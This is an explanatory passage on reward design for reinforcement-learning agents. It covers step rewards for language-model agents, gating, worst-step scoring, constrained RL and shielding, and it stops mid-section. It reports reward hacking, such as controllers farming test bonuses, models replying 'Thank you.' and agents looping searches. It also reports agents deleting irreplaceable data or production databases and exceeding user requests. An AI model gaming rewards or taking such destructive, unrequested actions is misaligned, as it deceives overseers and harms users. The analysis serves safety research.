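A designer can penalise a catastrophe only if the training program can detect it. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies failures that the program does not detect. It defines a trap state as a non-goal state from which every action leads to another trap state. For example, a robot that has pushed an object off the table can no longer put it in place. The robot is doomed, in the sense used earlier, but the episode continues until time runs out, and the robot receives no penalty or other signal that it has failed.

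Their method learns a per-step reward from the outcomes of whole episodes. It starts with a few successful demonstrations and collects failures as the agent practises. It then has to decide which parts of a failed episode to penalise. *RePO-VLA* (2026), a training method for robots, points out that a zero for the whole of a failed attempt is "too coarse", because the attempt may have begun well. Li and colleagues therefore give more weight to later steps. In an episode of $T$ steps, step $t$ has the weight

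$$w(t) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}\right)^{t}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how sharply the weight rises. With $T = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, the weight is 0.01 at step 25, 0.29 at step 50 and almost 1 at step 75.

Each state in a successful episode gets the label $+w(t)$ and each state in a failed one gets $-w(t)$. A neural network learns to predict these labels, and its predictions become the agent's reward. If a state appears equally often and equally late in successes and failures, its labels cancel out. The agent trains on this reward and produces new successes and failures, and the network then trains again on the old and new episodes together.

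Li and colleagues compared the method with six others on eight tasks, with five runs each. Four of the six infer a reward from successful demonstrations, one can use imperfect demonstrations, and one also learns from failures. The table shows average returns, and higher is better even when the returns are negative.

| Task | TW-CRL | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Simple maze | 273.1 | 208.2 |
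| Maze with traps, first version | 253.1 | 196.3 |
| Maze with traps, second version | 201.3 | 113.9 |
| MountainCar | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| Humanoid standing up | 144.7 | 135.4 |
| Four-legged walker | 24.3 | 18.7 |
| Robot arm reaching | −5.98 | −5.97 |
| Robot arm pushing | −34.9 | −76.1 |

The method earned clearly higher returns in the mazes and the pushing task, where an agent can get trapped, but also in the simple maze. It tied on MountainCar and reaching. Returns do not directly measure how often each agent got trapped.

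In further tests in the mazes with traps, agents learned more slowly and finished with lower returns when every state in an episode had the same weight, or when the method used only successes or only failures. In the first of these mazes, agents also found a shortcut that no demonstration had shown. The early steps of an episode carry almost no weight, so the reward gave agents little reason to follow the demonstrated route during those steps.

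The method still doesn't fully separate a wreck from a timeout. It assumes that every failed episode ends in a trap, so when a healthy agent runs out of time, the method labels its last position as a trap too. Later successful episodes that pass through that position can partly correct the label, while a real trap keeps its negative label because no successful episode passes through it.

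## What happens when language-model agents are rewarded step by step?

Step rewards have raised success rates in most recent experiments with language-model agents, though how much depends heavily on the baseline. These rewards mostly measure progress, so an agent that deletes the wrong files on its way to a correct result can earn as much as a careful one, or more.

A language-model agent uses tools by writing a command, reading the result and writing the next command, until it finishes or runs out of steps. In many such tasks, the environment reports only success or failure at the end, as *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) points out.

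### Comparing whole attempts

Developers often train these agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives a score $R_i$ at the end. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes every action in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

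Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds and scores 1, while the other seven fail and score 0. The successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65, and each failed one has an advantage of −0.38. *GEM* (2025) explains that this calculation treats a whole interaction as a single action. Training could instead restart the task from every turn and compare several ways of finishing it, but the number of attempts would grow exponentially.

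As with REINFORCE, the problem is that one score has to cover many actions. Say the task is to heat a mug and put it on a shelf, and the agent finds the mug in the successful attempt and in three of the failed ones. Finding the mug gets a total of $2.65 - 3 \times 0.38 = 1.51$, so training reinforces it overall, despite punishing it in three of the four attempts. But if the agent also opens an empty drawer in those four attempts, opening the drawer gets 1.51 too. To learn which action helped, the agent needs other groups of attempts, in which the two actions don't occur together.

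### Groups in which every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The agent learns nothing from the group. (A group in which every attempt succeeds is equally uninformative.)

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens early in training, using attempts at several long tasks by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model failed in 96.5% of attempts, and 85.6% of groups contained no success. If every task had the same 3.5% chance of success, only about 75% of groups of eight would contain no success. The higher figure suggests that the successes were concentrated in a few easier tasks, so the agent had even less to learn from on the hard ones.

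Zhang and colleagues used human annotators and a language model as a judge to assess the actions in failed attempts, and found that 72.2% gave some useful signal. This measure is generous, since an action could count just for running correctly.

A group with no successes does no harm, because it leaves the agent unchanged. In a group of eight with one success, GRPO lowers the probability of every step in the seven failures, including the good ones. It also gives each failure the same advantage, −0.38, whether the attempt ran out of time or wiped a disk.

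### Where step rewards come from

One source of step reward is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step. The training labels can come from people, which is expensive, or from finishing the task many times from each step and counting the successes, which takes a lot of computing. A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge without special training. (Progressive point matching uses a model to count intermediate results in this way.)

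Such judges often miss the step where an attempt goes wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 attempts at software, computer-use and science tasks, and had people mark the first mistake. They asked six leading models to find it. The highest accuracy was 26.8% on the software tasks and 32.3% on the computer-use tasks, and accuracy fell as the attempts got longer.

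Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, that located mistakes better than these judges. When the model was used to choose the best of several finished attempts, success on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-use tasks, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This doesn't show how well the model would work as a reward, because an agent trained against a judge can learn to exploit its errors, which can't happen when the judge only ranks finished attempts.

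*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, notes that researchers increasingly use step-level scores for both training and evaluation. It warns that if both scores rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, the evaluation will not reveal the mistake.

The environment can also supply step feedback, such as an error message after an invalid command. Different attempts often pass through the same state, and a 2025 method called GiGPO compares the actions taken there by what happened afterwards, without needing a judge.

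Three methods from 2026 get step rewards from hindsight, rubrics and attention. Their experiments used Qwen models of at most 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. All three papers use ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores in a simulated home by reading and writing text. In WebShop, it has to use a simulated online shop to buy a product that matches a description. Neither task has a catastrophic failure that scores worse than an ordinary one.

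### Credit in hindsight

It is easier to judge an action once the outcome is known. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the model the successful outcome of an attempt and measure how likely it would now be to take each action it took. In theory, the credit for an action should be multiplied by

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{state, final outcome})}{P(\text{action} \mid \text{state})}$$

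Suppose the agent opens the fridge 20% of the time, but would open it 40% of the time if it knew how the successful attempt ended. The ratio is 2, so opening the fridge gets double credit. An action that becomes less likely in hindsight gets less credit.

In practice, Tan and colleagues replace the denominator with the average of the numerator across all actions in the attempt. This saves them from estimating the original probability, but it can give too much credit to routine actions. An action the model would almost certainly take whatever the outcome should have a ratio of 1, but this method can give it a ratio well above 1.

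The method multiplies this ratio by the discounted final score, compares the results across the group and adds them to the GRPO advantage. In a successful attempt, this addition never lowers an action's advantage. In a failed attempt, the final score is zero, so the product is zero for every action. The method therefore separates good steps from irrelevant ones only in successful attempts, and a group with no successful attempts still provides no training signal.

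The 7-billion-parameter model's average success rate over three training runs rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. Spreading the credit over neighbouring steps raised success on ALFWorld to 96.9%. The agent also needed about 5.8 steps in WebShop instead of 7.8. The hindsight calculation took only 8.3% of training time.

GiGPO had already reached 90.8% and 72.8%, so the gain over the best earlier method, before adding the spreading of credit, was about one percentage point on each task. On seven question sets that the agent answers using a search engine, the paper reports an average of 48.3%, against 47.2% for GiGPO. But the seven published scores average 47.3%, only 0.1 percentage points above GiGPO.

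### A checklist for every step

Zhang and colleagues designed their method for groups in which no attempt succeeds. Before training, a language model writes a checklist, or rubric, for each type of task. Its items describe useful evidence, such as finding a relevant object; parts of the task to complete; and invalid actions, such as a command the environment cannot run. During training, the method checks each step against the checklist using the environment's response, without calling a judge model.

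The step reward has two parts. One, weighted 20%, rewards or penalises the agent every time a step matches an item. The other, weighted 80%, rewards each positive item only the first time a step matches it. The method then compares steps that different attempts took in similar situations and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. If every attempt fails, the GRPO advantage is zero, but the agent can still learn from the comparison which steps were better.

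The reward for new items is the increase in a running total, which resembles a change in potential. However, the agent keeps the total when the episode ends, even if the attempt failed, so the best policy may change. The total has an upper limit, so the agent cannot collect this part of the reward endlessly, but it can earn the smaller part repeatedly for the same item.

Step rewards sped up training most on a task that involves two objects. With them, the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 69.2% of the time after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO reached only 46.7% after 6,400. On a task that involves cooling an object, step rewards gave a slightly lower success rate than GRPO but with fewer attempts (53.8% after 3,840, compared with 57.7% after 6,400).

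By the end of training, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 83.3% and 75.0% for GRPO. GraphGPO, which credits steps according to how they connect to successful endings, reached 93.3% and 80.3%. GraphGPO does well despite depending on successes, perhaps because they are common later in training.

Both parts of the reward improved performance. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part that rewards repeated matches, the smaller model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. Removing the part that rewards new items hurt performance more. The rubrics also give the agent information about each type of task that GRPO doesn't provide, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of earlier reward.

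### Tracing the model's attention

*ATTNSR* (2026) takes step rewards from the model's own attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of later parts. The method starts at the last step of an attempt and follows these weights backwards. If $G_{jk}$ is the attention that step $j$ pays to an earlier step $k$, the relevance of step $k$ is

$$a_k = 0.85 \sum_{j > k} a_j\,G_{jk}$$

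with a relevance of 1 for the last step. Suppose step 4 is the last and pays attention of 0.2 to step 3 and 0.1 to step 1, while step 3 pays 0.3 to step 1. Step 3 then has a relevance of 0.17. Step 1 has $0.85 \times (0.1 + 0.17 \times 0.3) = 0.13$, partly through its influence on step 3.

After correcting for a tendency to favour recent steps, the method turns these values into shares that add up to 1. The total reward to be shared out is

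$$B = 0.25\,C\,(R - \bar{R})$$

where $R$ is the attempt's final score, $\bar{R}$ is a running average of past scores, and $C$, between 0 and 1, is lower when the attention is weak, scattered or inconsistent. If the average score is 0.6 and $C$ is 1, a success shares out 0.1 points among its steps and a failure shares out −0.15. The agent also receives the final score as usual.

In a task with only success and failure, a failed attempt can therefore never score more than a successful one, so the agent cannot gain by collecting step rewards instead of finishing. But attention shows which steps the model relied on, not whether they were good, so a correct early step that influenced the rest of a failed attempt gets one of the largest penalties. The method may also change which policy is best, because $C$ can differ between two equally successful attempts.

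The experiments compared this method with PPO rewarded only at the end of the episode. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the method raised ALFWorld success from 91.2% to 97.1%, so the agent failed 8 of the 274 test tasks instead of 24. Giving later steps steadily larger shares of the reward, without attention, raised success only to 92.3%. A version with a language model as judge solved 265 tasks, one fewer than the attention method.

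The gains were smaller elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, success rose from 28.6% to 30.9%, which was not statistically significant after correction for testing three tasks. On WebShop, success rose from 40.2% to 41.0%, but the average score for partly correct purchases fell from 70.7% to 69.7%, and the agent took about two more steps per task. *ATTNSR* suggests that step rewards may help less when tasks are short. Each result comes from a single training run, so even the significant ALFWorld gain could be partly luck.

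### How much depends on the baseline

The table compares the main results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Study | Reward at the end only | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues (hindsight) | GRPO | 77.6% → 91.4% | 66.1% → 73.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues (rubrics) | GRPO | 83.3% → 94.5% | 75.0% → 83.8% |
| *ATTNSR* (attention) | PPO | 91.2% → 97.1% | 40.2% → 41.0% |

The PPO agent in the last row reached 91.2% on ALFWorld without any step reward, about the same as the hindsight method. On WebShop, GRPO in the second row did better than the hindsight method in the first. The studies used different training set-ups, so we can't rank the methods from these figures, but they show that changes in the set-up can matter as much as step rewards.

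PPO also trains a critic to predict returns, so the agent gets some feedback on individual steps even when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO has no critic, so step rewards can help more.

### Eight bonuses and no working programs

A project by two students in a Stanford course shows how step rewards can fail completely. They trained a controller to direct a language model that repairs buggy programs. At each step, the controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests or stopping. It could take at most 20 steps and earned 1 point only if it stopped when all the tests visible to it passed.

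In one version, the students added eight smaller rewards and penalties to encourage careful checking. They trained five controllers with each reward and tested them on 29 problems.

| Reward | Problems solved | Steps per episode in training |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the end | 73.6% | 6.4 |
| Success minus the cost of computing | 78.2% | 5.2 |
| Success plus eight step terms | 0% | 14.5 |

All five controllers trained with the per-step reward terms solved no tasks by the end of training. Four of them had solved about 80% to 90% of a smaller sample early in training, then lost the ability as they learned to collect bonuses. They ran tests on 31% of steps and chose to stop on 4%, while the controllers penalized for computing ran tests on 8% and chose to stop on 19%.

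Stopping earned the controller the point for success, but it could then earn no more bonuses. A new valid test earned 0.05 points, and a test that caught a bug earned 0.10. If a test earned both, seven such tests were worth more than repairing the program. The controller could earn the 0.10 only while the bug was still there. It also earned 0.05 for each test that stopped failing but lost nothing when a test started to fail, so it could have gained by breaking the program and repairing it again, much like the bicycle that rode in circles.

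The students had already closed one loophole by rewarding only the first test run after each edit, but the controllers still collapsed. In the final evaluation, the controller always chose its top-ranked action, with no random variation, so it would never stop if it never ranked stopping first. This may explain why the result was exactly zero.

This result comes from one badly balanced set of rewards in a very small experiment. The controller had about 7,000 parameters and took about 4,000 steps in each training run. The students did not test the effect of removing the eight terms one at a time. The other two rewards barely changed the controller from its random starting point, and neither produced a controller that beat a single call to the language model, which solved 79.3% of the problems. The students note that much larger models have also exploited step rewards when writing code, and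 that researchers have countered this by giving those rewards only if the final program works.

The attention method avoids this failure because its step rewards are positive only after an above-average outcome and can never total more than 0.25 points, whereas the eight bonuses had no such limit.

### When the agent deletes something

An agent can cause irreversible harm and still complete its task. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. The build then succeeded, and the attempt counted as solved.

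With a reward only for success, GRPO would reinforce the deletion along with everything else in that attempt. Step rewards could make this worse. The hindsight method would probably give the deletion extra credit, because it freed the space that the build needed and so looks like one of the most useful actions. Attention-based credit could do the same if later steps relied on the deletion. The rubrics would not penalise the deletion as invalid, because the command ran correctly.

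A judge that finds mistakes might not help either. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it leads the agent away from any path that could still solve the task. A deletion that helps the agent finish isn't a mistake under that definition, so they checked for safety violations separately. A designer who wants to discourage such deletions has to detect them and score them as harm.

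GRPO also weakens large penalties because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds and scores 1, six are unfinished and score 0, and one deletes important data. The table shows how the advantages change with the score given to the deletion.

| Score for the deletion | Success | Each unfinished attempt | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
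| 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| −1 | 2.00 | 0 | −2.00 |
| −10 | 0.63 | 0.33 | −2.63 |
| −100 | 0.40 | 0.37 | −2.65 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 barely changes the deletion's advantage. It mainly removes the difference in advantage between success and an unfinished attempt, because both now score well compared with the deletion.

This can make GRPO favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent has two ways to do a task and uses each half the time. The careful way succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise runs out of time. The reckless way succeeds 99% of the time and otherwise deletes important data. If success scores 1, running out of time scores 0 and deletion scores −100, the expected score is 0.90 for the careful way and −0.01 for the reckless one. But in groups of eight, GRPO pushes the agent towards the reckless way. About 96% of groups contain no deletion, and in those the reckless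 way succeeds more often. In the others, the deletion's advantage cannot fall below −2.65, however large the penalty. If GRPO subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the deletion's advantage would grow with the penalty.

OpenAI has trained its coding agents to avoid destroying data. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that earlier models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and rewarded the agent if it never undid them during the attempt. The system card does not compare this reward with one given at each step.

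OpenAI wanted its next generation of models to avoid overwriting data without needing extra warnings in their instructions. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a measure that counts an attempt as successful only if the agent completes the task and overwrites nothing it shouldn't. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, matched its predecessor on this measure but did slightly worse when judged only on avoiding overwrites. It also more often went beyond what users had asked for, though this was still rare.

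eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes users' reports of serious losses. An investor said he lost almost all the files on his computer after giving the agent full access, and a developer said it cleared their live database by running destructive tests. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often such losses happen.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. OpenAI had changed many things, including the early training data and the grading in reinforcement learning, so the improvement cannot be credited to any one reward.

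Academic papers also describe ways to detect or discourage harmful actions. *RUBAS* (2026) gives each complete attempt separate scores for helpfulness and for the safety of the tools used, their inputs, and the final response. Agents trained with these scores became safer and remained useful. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes earlier methods that penalise an agent for making states unreachable, or that learn from the order of events which actions cannot be undone. It also notes that a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools lets developers label a tool as destructive. Training could use these labels to penalise a dangerous call immediately, although the standard treats them only as hints.

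Some evidence suggests that agents retain safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), 84% of the safety gains survived later training for helpfulness. Those agents learned from preferences between responses rather than step rewards, so the result doesn't show whether rewards for progress would erode the gains more.

No published study seems to have compared step rewards with end-only rewards for language-model agents in an environment where a harmful action ends the episode or cancels its score. Training programs already cancel scores for milder failures. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that gives a response no reward if it exceeds a length limit, and *ATTNSR* gives a final score of zero to any attempt with a formatting error, even if the agent had made progress. A training program could apply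 the same rule to an agent that deletes a database.

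## Can one fatal step be made to outweigh all the others?

A return is a sum of rewards, so enough small gains can outweigh the penalty for a disaster. Suppose nine steps of an episode score +1 each and a final, fatal step scores −5. The total is 4, while an agent that takes ten cautious steps worth 0.3 each gets only 3, so training favours the agent that ended in disaster. A penalty of 10 would reverse this ranking, but an agent that took twenty good steps before the disaster would again score higher than the cautious one.

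The designer can change how the step scores are combined instead of raising the penalty. One option is to score the episode by its worst step. Another, called gating, is to count the step rewards only if the final outcome passes a check.

| Episode | Sum | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine steps at +1, then a fatal one at −5 | 4 | −5 | 0 |
| Ten steps at +0.3, task completed | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
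| Ten steps at +0.3, out of time | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The minimum and the gate both rank the disaster below the completed task. But the minimum gives the same score whether or not the agent finishes, and the gate gives a disaster the same score as a timeout. A designer can also handle safety outside the reward, by limiting how often harm may happen or blocking dangerous actions.

### Scoring an episode by its worst step

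Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, apply the minimum to language models that solve mathematics problems. Their method, PURE, trains the language model to raise the lowest score that a process reward model gives to any step. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

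One rule gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst score, because those steps helped lead there, and gives later steps a return of zero. Suppose a ten-step solution has a score of −5 on the seventh step and +1 on each of the others. Under this rule, the first seven steps each have a return of −5. With an undiscounted sum, the first step has a return of 4 and the eighth a return of 3, so training may reinforce both even though the solution is wrong.

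An ordinary training program adds rewards up, so PURE rescales the step scores first:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight that is larger for steps with lower scores. With $T = 1$, the bad step in the example gets 98% of the weight and the rescaled scores add up to −4.87. As $T$ approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 100% and the sum approaches the lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues set $T$ to 0.1.

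They trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. With the usual sum of step scores as the reward, training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 one model's average accuracy had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The process reward model gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem, so the sum rewarded the language model for writing those remarks and never solving anything.

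With the minimum, training on step scores stayed stable for over 200 training steps. On one benchmark, it reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many training steps. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the best version saved during each run.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
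| Final answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only (minimum) | 45.6% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores, plus answers to 10% of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

(For step scores alone, the paper gives the middle model an average of 49.3%, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3%.)

The mixed reward's 53.3% average is high largely because of one benchmark, where it reached 82.5% and the other two rewards reached 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, each of the three rewards averages between 45% and 46%. The mixed reward also came first with the other two models, by 2 to 3 percentage points, so it probably helps, but by less than the middle column suggests.

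### What the minimum leaves open

When step scores were the only reward, taking the minimum postponed reward hacking but did not prevent it. After 270 training steps, the step reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. The language model had learned to reply with "Thank you." or nothing. A process reward model judges each step from the text before it, so it found no error in these replies and could not detect that no solution would follow.

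Scoring an episode by its lowest step reward makes ending early attractive, because the minimum doesn't count progress. If the ten-step robot could end its episode early, it would score 1 for a single careful metre, the same as for ten. Adding a reward for correct answers fixes the problem, because an empty reply never earns it.

Cheng and colleagues also found hacks that came from other parts of the training set-up. When they compared each attempt with the other attempts' average reward per step, solutions with more steps were at a disadvantage, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, the model began to write long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

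*Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for training on the minimum step score, using medical multiple-choice questions. This raised a Llama model's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Training on the mean left accuracy 0.9 points below the untrained model's, even though the mean score rose almost to 1, the highest possible.

A model can raise its mean step score by adding easy steps. One step at 0.1 and four at 0.9 average 0.74, and five more steps at 0.9 raise the average to 0.82, while the minimum stays at 0.1. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models did this by splitting simple operations into needless sub-steps. Fan and colleagues also gave a score of zero to any response without a readable answer, which rules out empty replies.

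The minimum step score depends heavily on the scorer's accuracy. If the scorer marks 2% of good steps as bad, it will mark at least one step as bad in 18% of flawless ten-step solutions and 64% of flawless fifty-step ones. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) objects to using either the minimum or the product of the step scores for this reason. In its experiments, a small model solved 14.2% of the problems in one benchmark after training on the product, compared with 39.8% after training on final answers. The experiments did not include a model trained on the minimum.

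All these experiments involve answering questions, where a wrong step destroys nothing. A model can make a mistake in one line and correct it in the next, yet taking the minimum still gives the whole solution the mistaken line's score. Scoring by the worst step suits a real catastrophe better, but a scorer for robots or software agents would have to recognise the fatal step, and no experiment here tests that. Also, because the return after the worst step is zero, an agent that has already done serious harm has no reason to avoid slightly smaller harm if the episode continues.

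### Counting step rewards only if the outcome passes

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, tested gating on a language-model agent that fixes bugs in software. The agent's total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \begin{cases} \sum_t r_t & \text{if } R_{\text{outcome}} \ge g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The outcome reward is −2 if the agent never submits its work, −1 if it submits without changing any code, 0 if its change fails the tests and 10 if the change passes. Each step can earn up to 0.4 points for a correctly formatted command that runs and uses a suitable tool. In the main experiment, $g$ was 0, so the gate opened for any submitted code change, even one that failed the tests.

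The agent has 15 turns. Without the gate, it can earn $15 \times 0.4 - 2 = 4$ points by running valid commands until its turns run out, but only 2 by submitting a faulty fix on its fifth turn. With the gate, it gets −2 if it runs out of turns and still gets 2 for the faulty fix.

Agents trained without the gate behaved as this arithmetic predicts, repeating text searches until they ran out of turns. The table shows how a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from GitHub.

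| Training | Submitted | Changed the code, then submitted | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Summed rewards, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated rewards, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated rewards, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the agent did not get better at fixing bugs. After 75 steps, it submitted without changing any code in about 71% of attempts. Those attempts earned no step rewards, so much of the rise in submissions may come from the outcome reward, which scores an empty submission one point higher than no submission. The gate also leaves an incentive to waste time, since a faulty fix submitted on the last turn earns up to 6 points instead of 2.

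Sun and colleagues also tried other thresholds. The agent improved more slowly when the gate opened only for a change that passed the tests than when it opened for any submission. A model that fixes one bug in 500 almost never opens a gate that strict, so it has to learn from the outcome reward alone.

### What failed episodes can still teach

If a wrong answer cancels all step rewards, the agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, which is also the main weakness of episode-end reward. *HaPRL* (2026), a training method for agents that search for visual information, multiplies the score for an agent's steps by 1 if its answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. The step scores therefore help to rank correct attempts but not wrong ones. *StructReward* (2026) uses the same multiplication so that partly correct reasoning cannot make up for a wrong answer.

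Groups without a success can be the majority. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 82.9% of the problems in a hard mathematics set, and still earned none on 78.2% after one pass of training on final answers.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore reverse the gate. The agent learns only from the final answers if some attempts in a group succeed and others fail, and from the step scores if every attempt fails. Compared with using final answers alone, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 3 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model did worse on most of the benchmarks when they used step scores on every problem than with the reversed gate.

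For an agent that can do damage, the reversed gate removes protection in groups where every attempt fails. Unless the step scorer detects the damage, an attempt that ends in disaster after many good steps could teach the agent to repeat those steps, and could score higher than a harmless timeout.

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, suggests gating only some of the rewards, meaning that the agent gets those only if it succeeds. Verma had trained a search agent on a weighted sum of rewards for correctness and several extras, such as low cost. The total reward stayed at about 0.50 while the agent's accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Rewarding the extras only when the answer was correct solved the problem, but Verma warns that a hard gate gives an agent nothing to learn from if it never succeeds.

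The book recommends penalising unsafe actions whether or not the agent succeeds, rewarding progress only when a check confirms that the environment has changed, and gating extras such as efficiency. The penalty for unsafe actions distinguishes a disaster from a timeout, which a gate alone does not do.

But the size of that penalty matters again when an agent does harm and still succeeds. A gate that checked only the build would have opened for the agent that deleted experimental results to free disk space. The final check would also have to look for missing data to keep the gate closed. A gate that closes on every catastrophe does at least as much as an override to zero in the robot example, and it also withholds step rewards when the agent fails harmlessly.

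### Setting a limit on harm

A designer may find it easier to decide how often a catastrophe is acceptable than how many points it should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward and records it as a separate cost. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives the standard formulation:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit on that cost. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, $J_C$ is the probability that an episode ends in catastrophe. A limit of 0.05 then allows catastrophes in at most 5% of episodes, regardless of how much progress the agent makes.

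The ten-step robot can meet this limit exactly, although no fixed penalty could make it do so. Its best policy is to move carefully for nine steps, then move fast on the last step half the time. It falls in 5% of episodes and covers 10.4 metres on average, compared with 10 metres if it is always careful.

Most algorithms enforce the limit by turning the cost back into a self-adjusting penalty. They maximise

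$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

and adjust $\lambda$ until the agent meets the limit. For the robot, the right value of $\lambda$ is 8, the penalty at which a fast last move stops being worthwhile. The designer doesn't have to calculate it, because the algorithm searches for it.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is equivalent to the original problem if at least one policy is strictly safe, which usually means that its cost is strictly below the limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a limit of zero, since no policy has a negative cost.

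A small change in $\lambda$ around 8 switches which policy is best for the robot, so adjustments to $\lambda$ can easily overshoot. *CSPO* (2026) tries to steady them by scaling each one according to how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy.

Every large change to $\lambda$ also slows training, because a network trained on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost has to relearn its estimates, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains. PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained version of PPO, avoids some of this relearning by estimating future reward and future cost separately.

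Even with a separate cost, the agent learns that an action is dangerous by causing harm or coming close to it, unless the designer supplies the cost estimates. The cost limit applies to the policy the algorithm is searching for, not to the ones it tries during training. Measuring the risk of a rare catastrophe also takes many episodes. An agent with a 0.1% risk per episode has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 episodes without a catastrophe, so a designer needs about that many clean episodes to be fairly confident that the risk is below 0.1%.

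### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is too dangerous. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the shield once, before training, from a model of the environment. In one of its tasks, where an agent could slip into lava, an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but had accidents throughout training, while a shielded agent had only a few. Because the shield is separate from the agent's network, it keeps working even if the network loses what it learned about the danger.

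Designers often lack an exact model of the environment. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. The shield estimates these probabilities from the agent's experience. For each action, it then calculates the chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. It allows the actions for which this chance is at least 95%. If no action reaches 95%, it allows only those within one percentage point of the safest.

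They compared the shield with an ordinary agent that received a strong penalty for unsafe states. In Gravity, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. In Crossroads, it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road where it may slip into an unsafe state. The table shows averages over 100 training runs.

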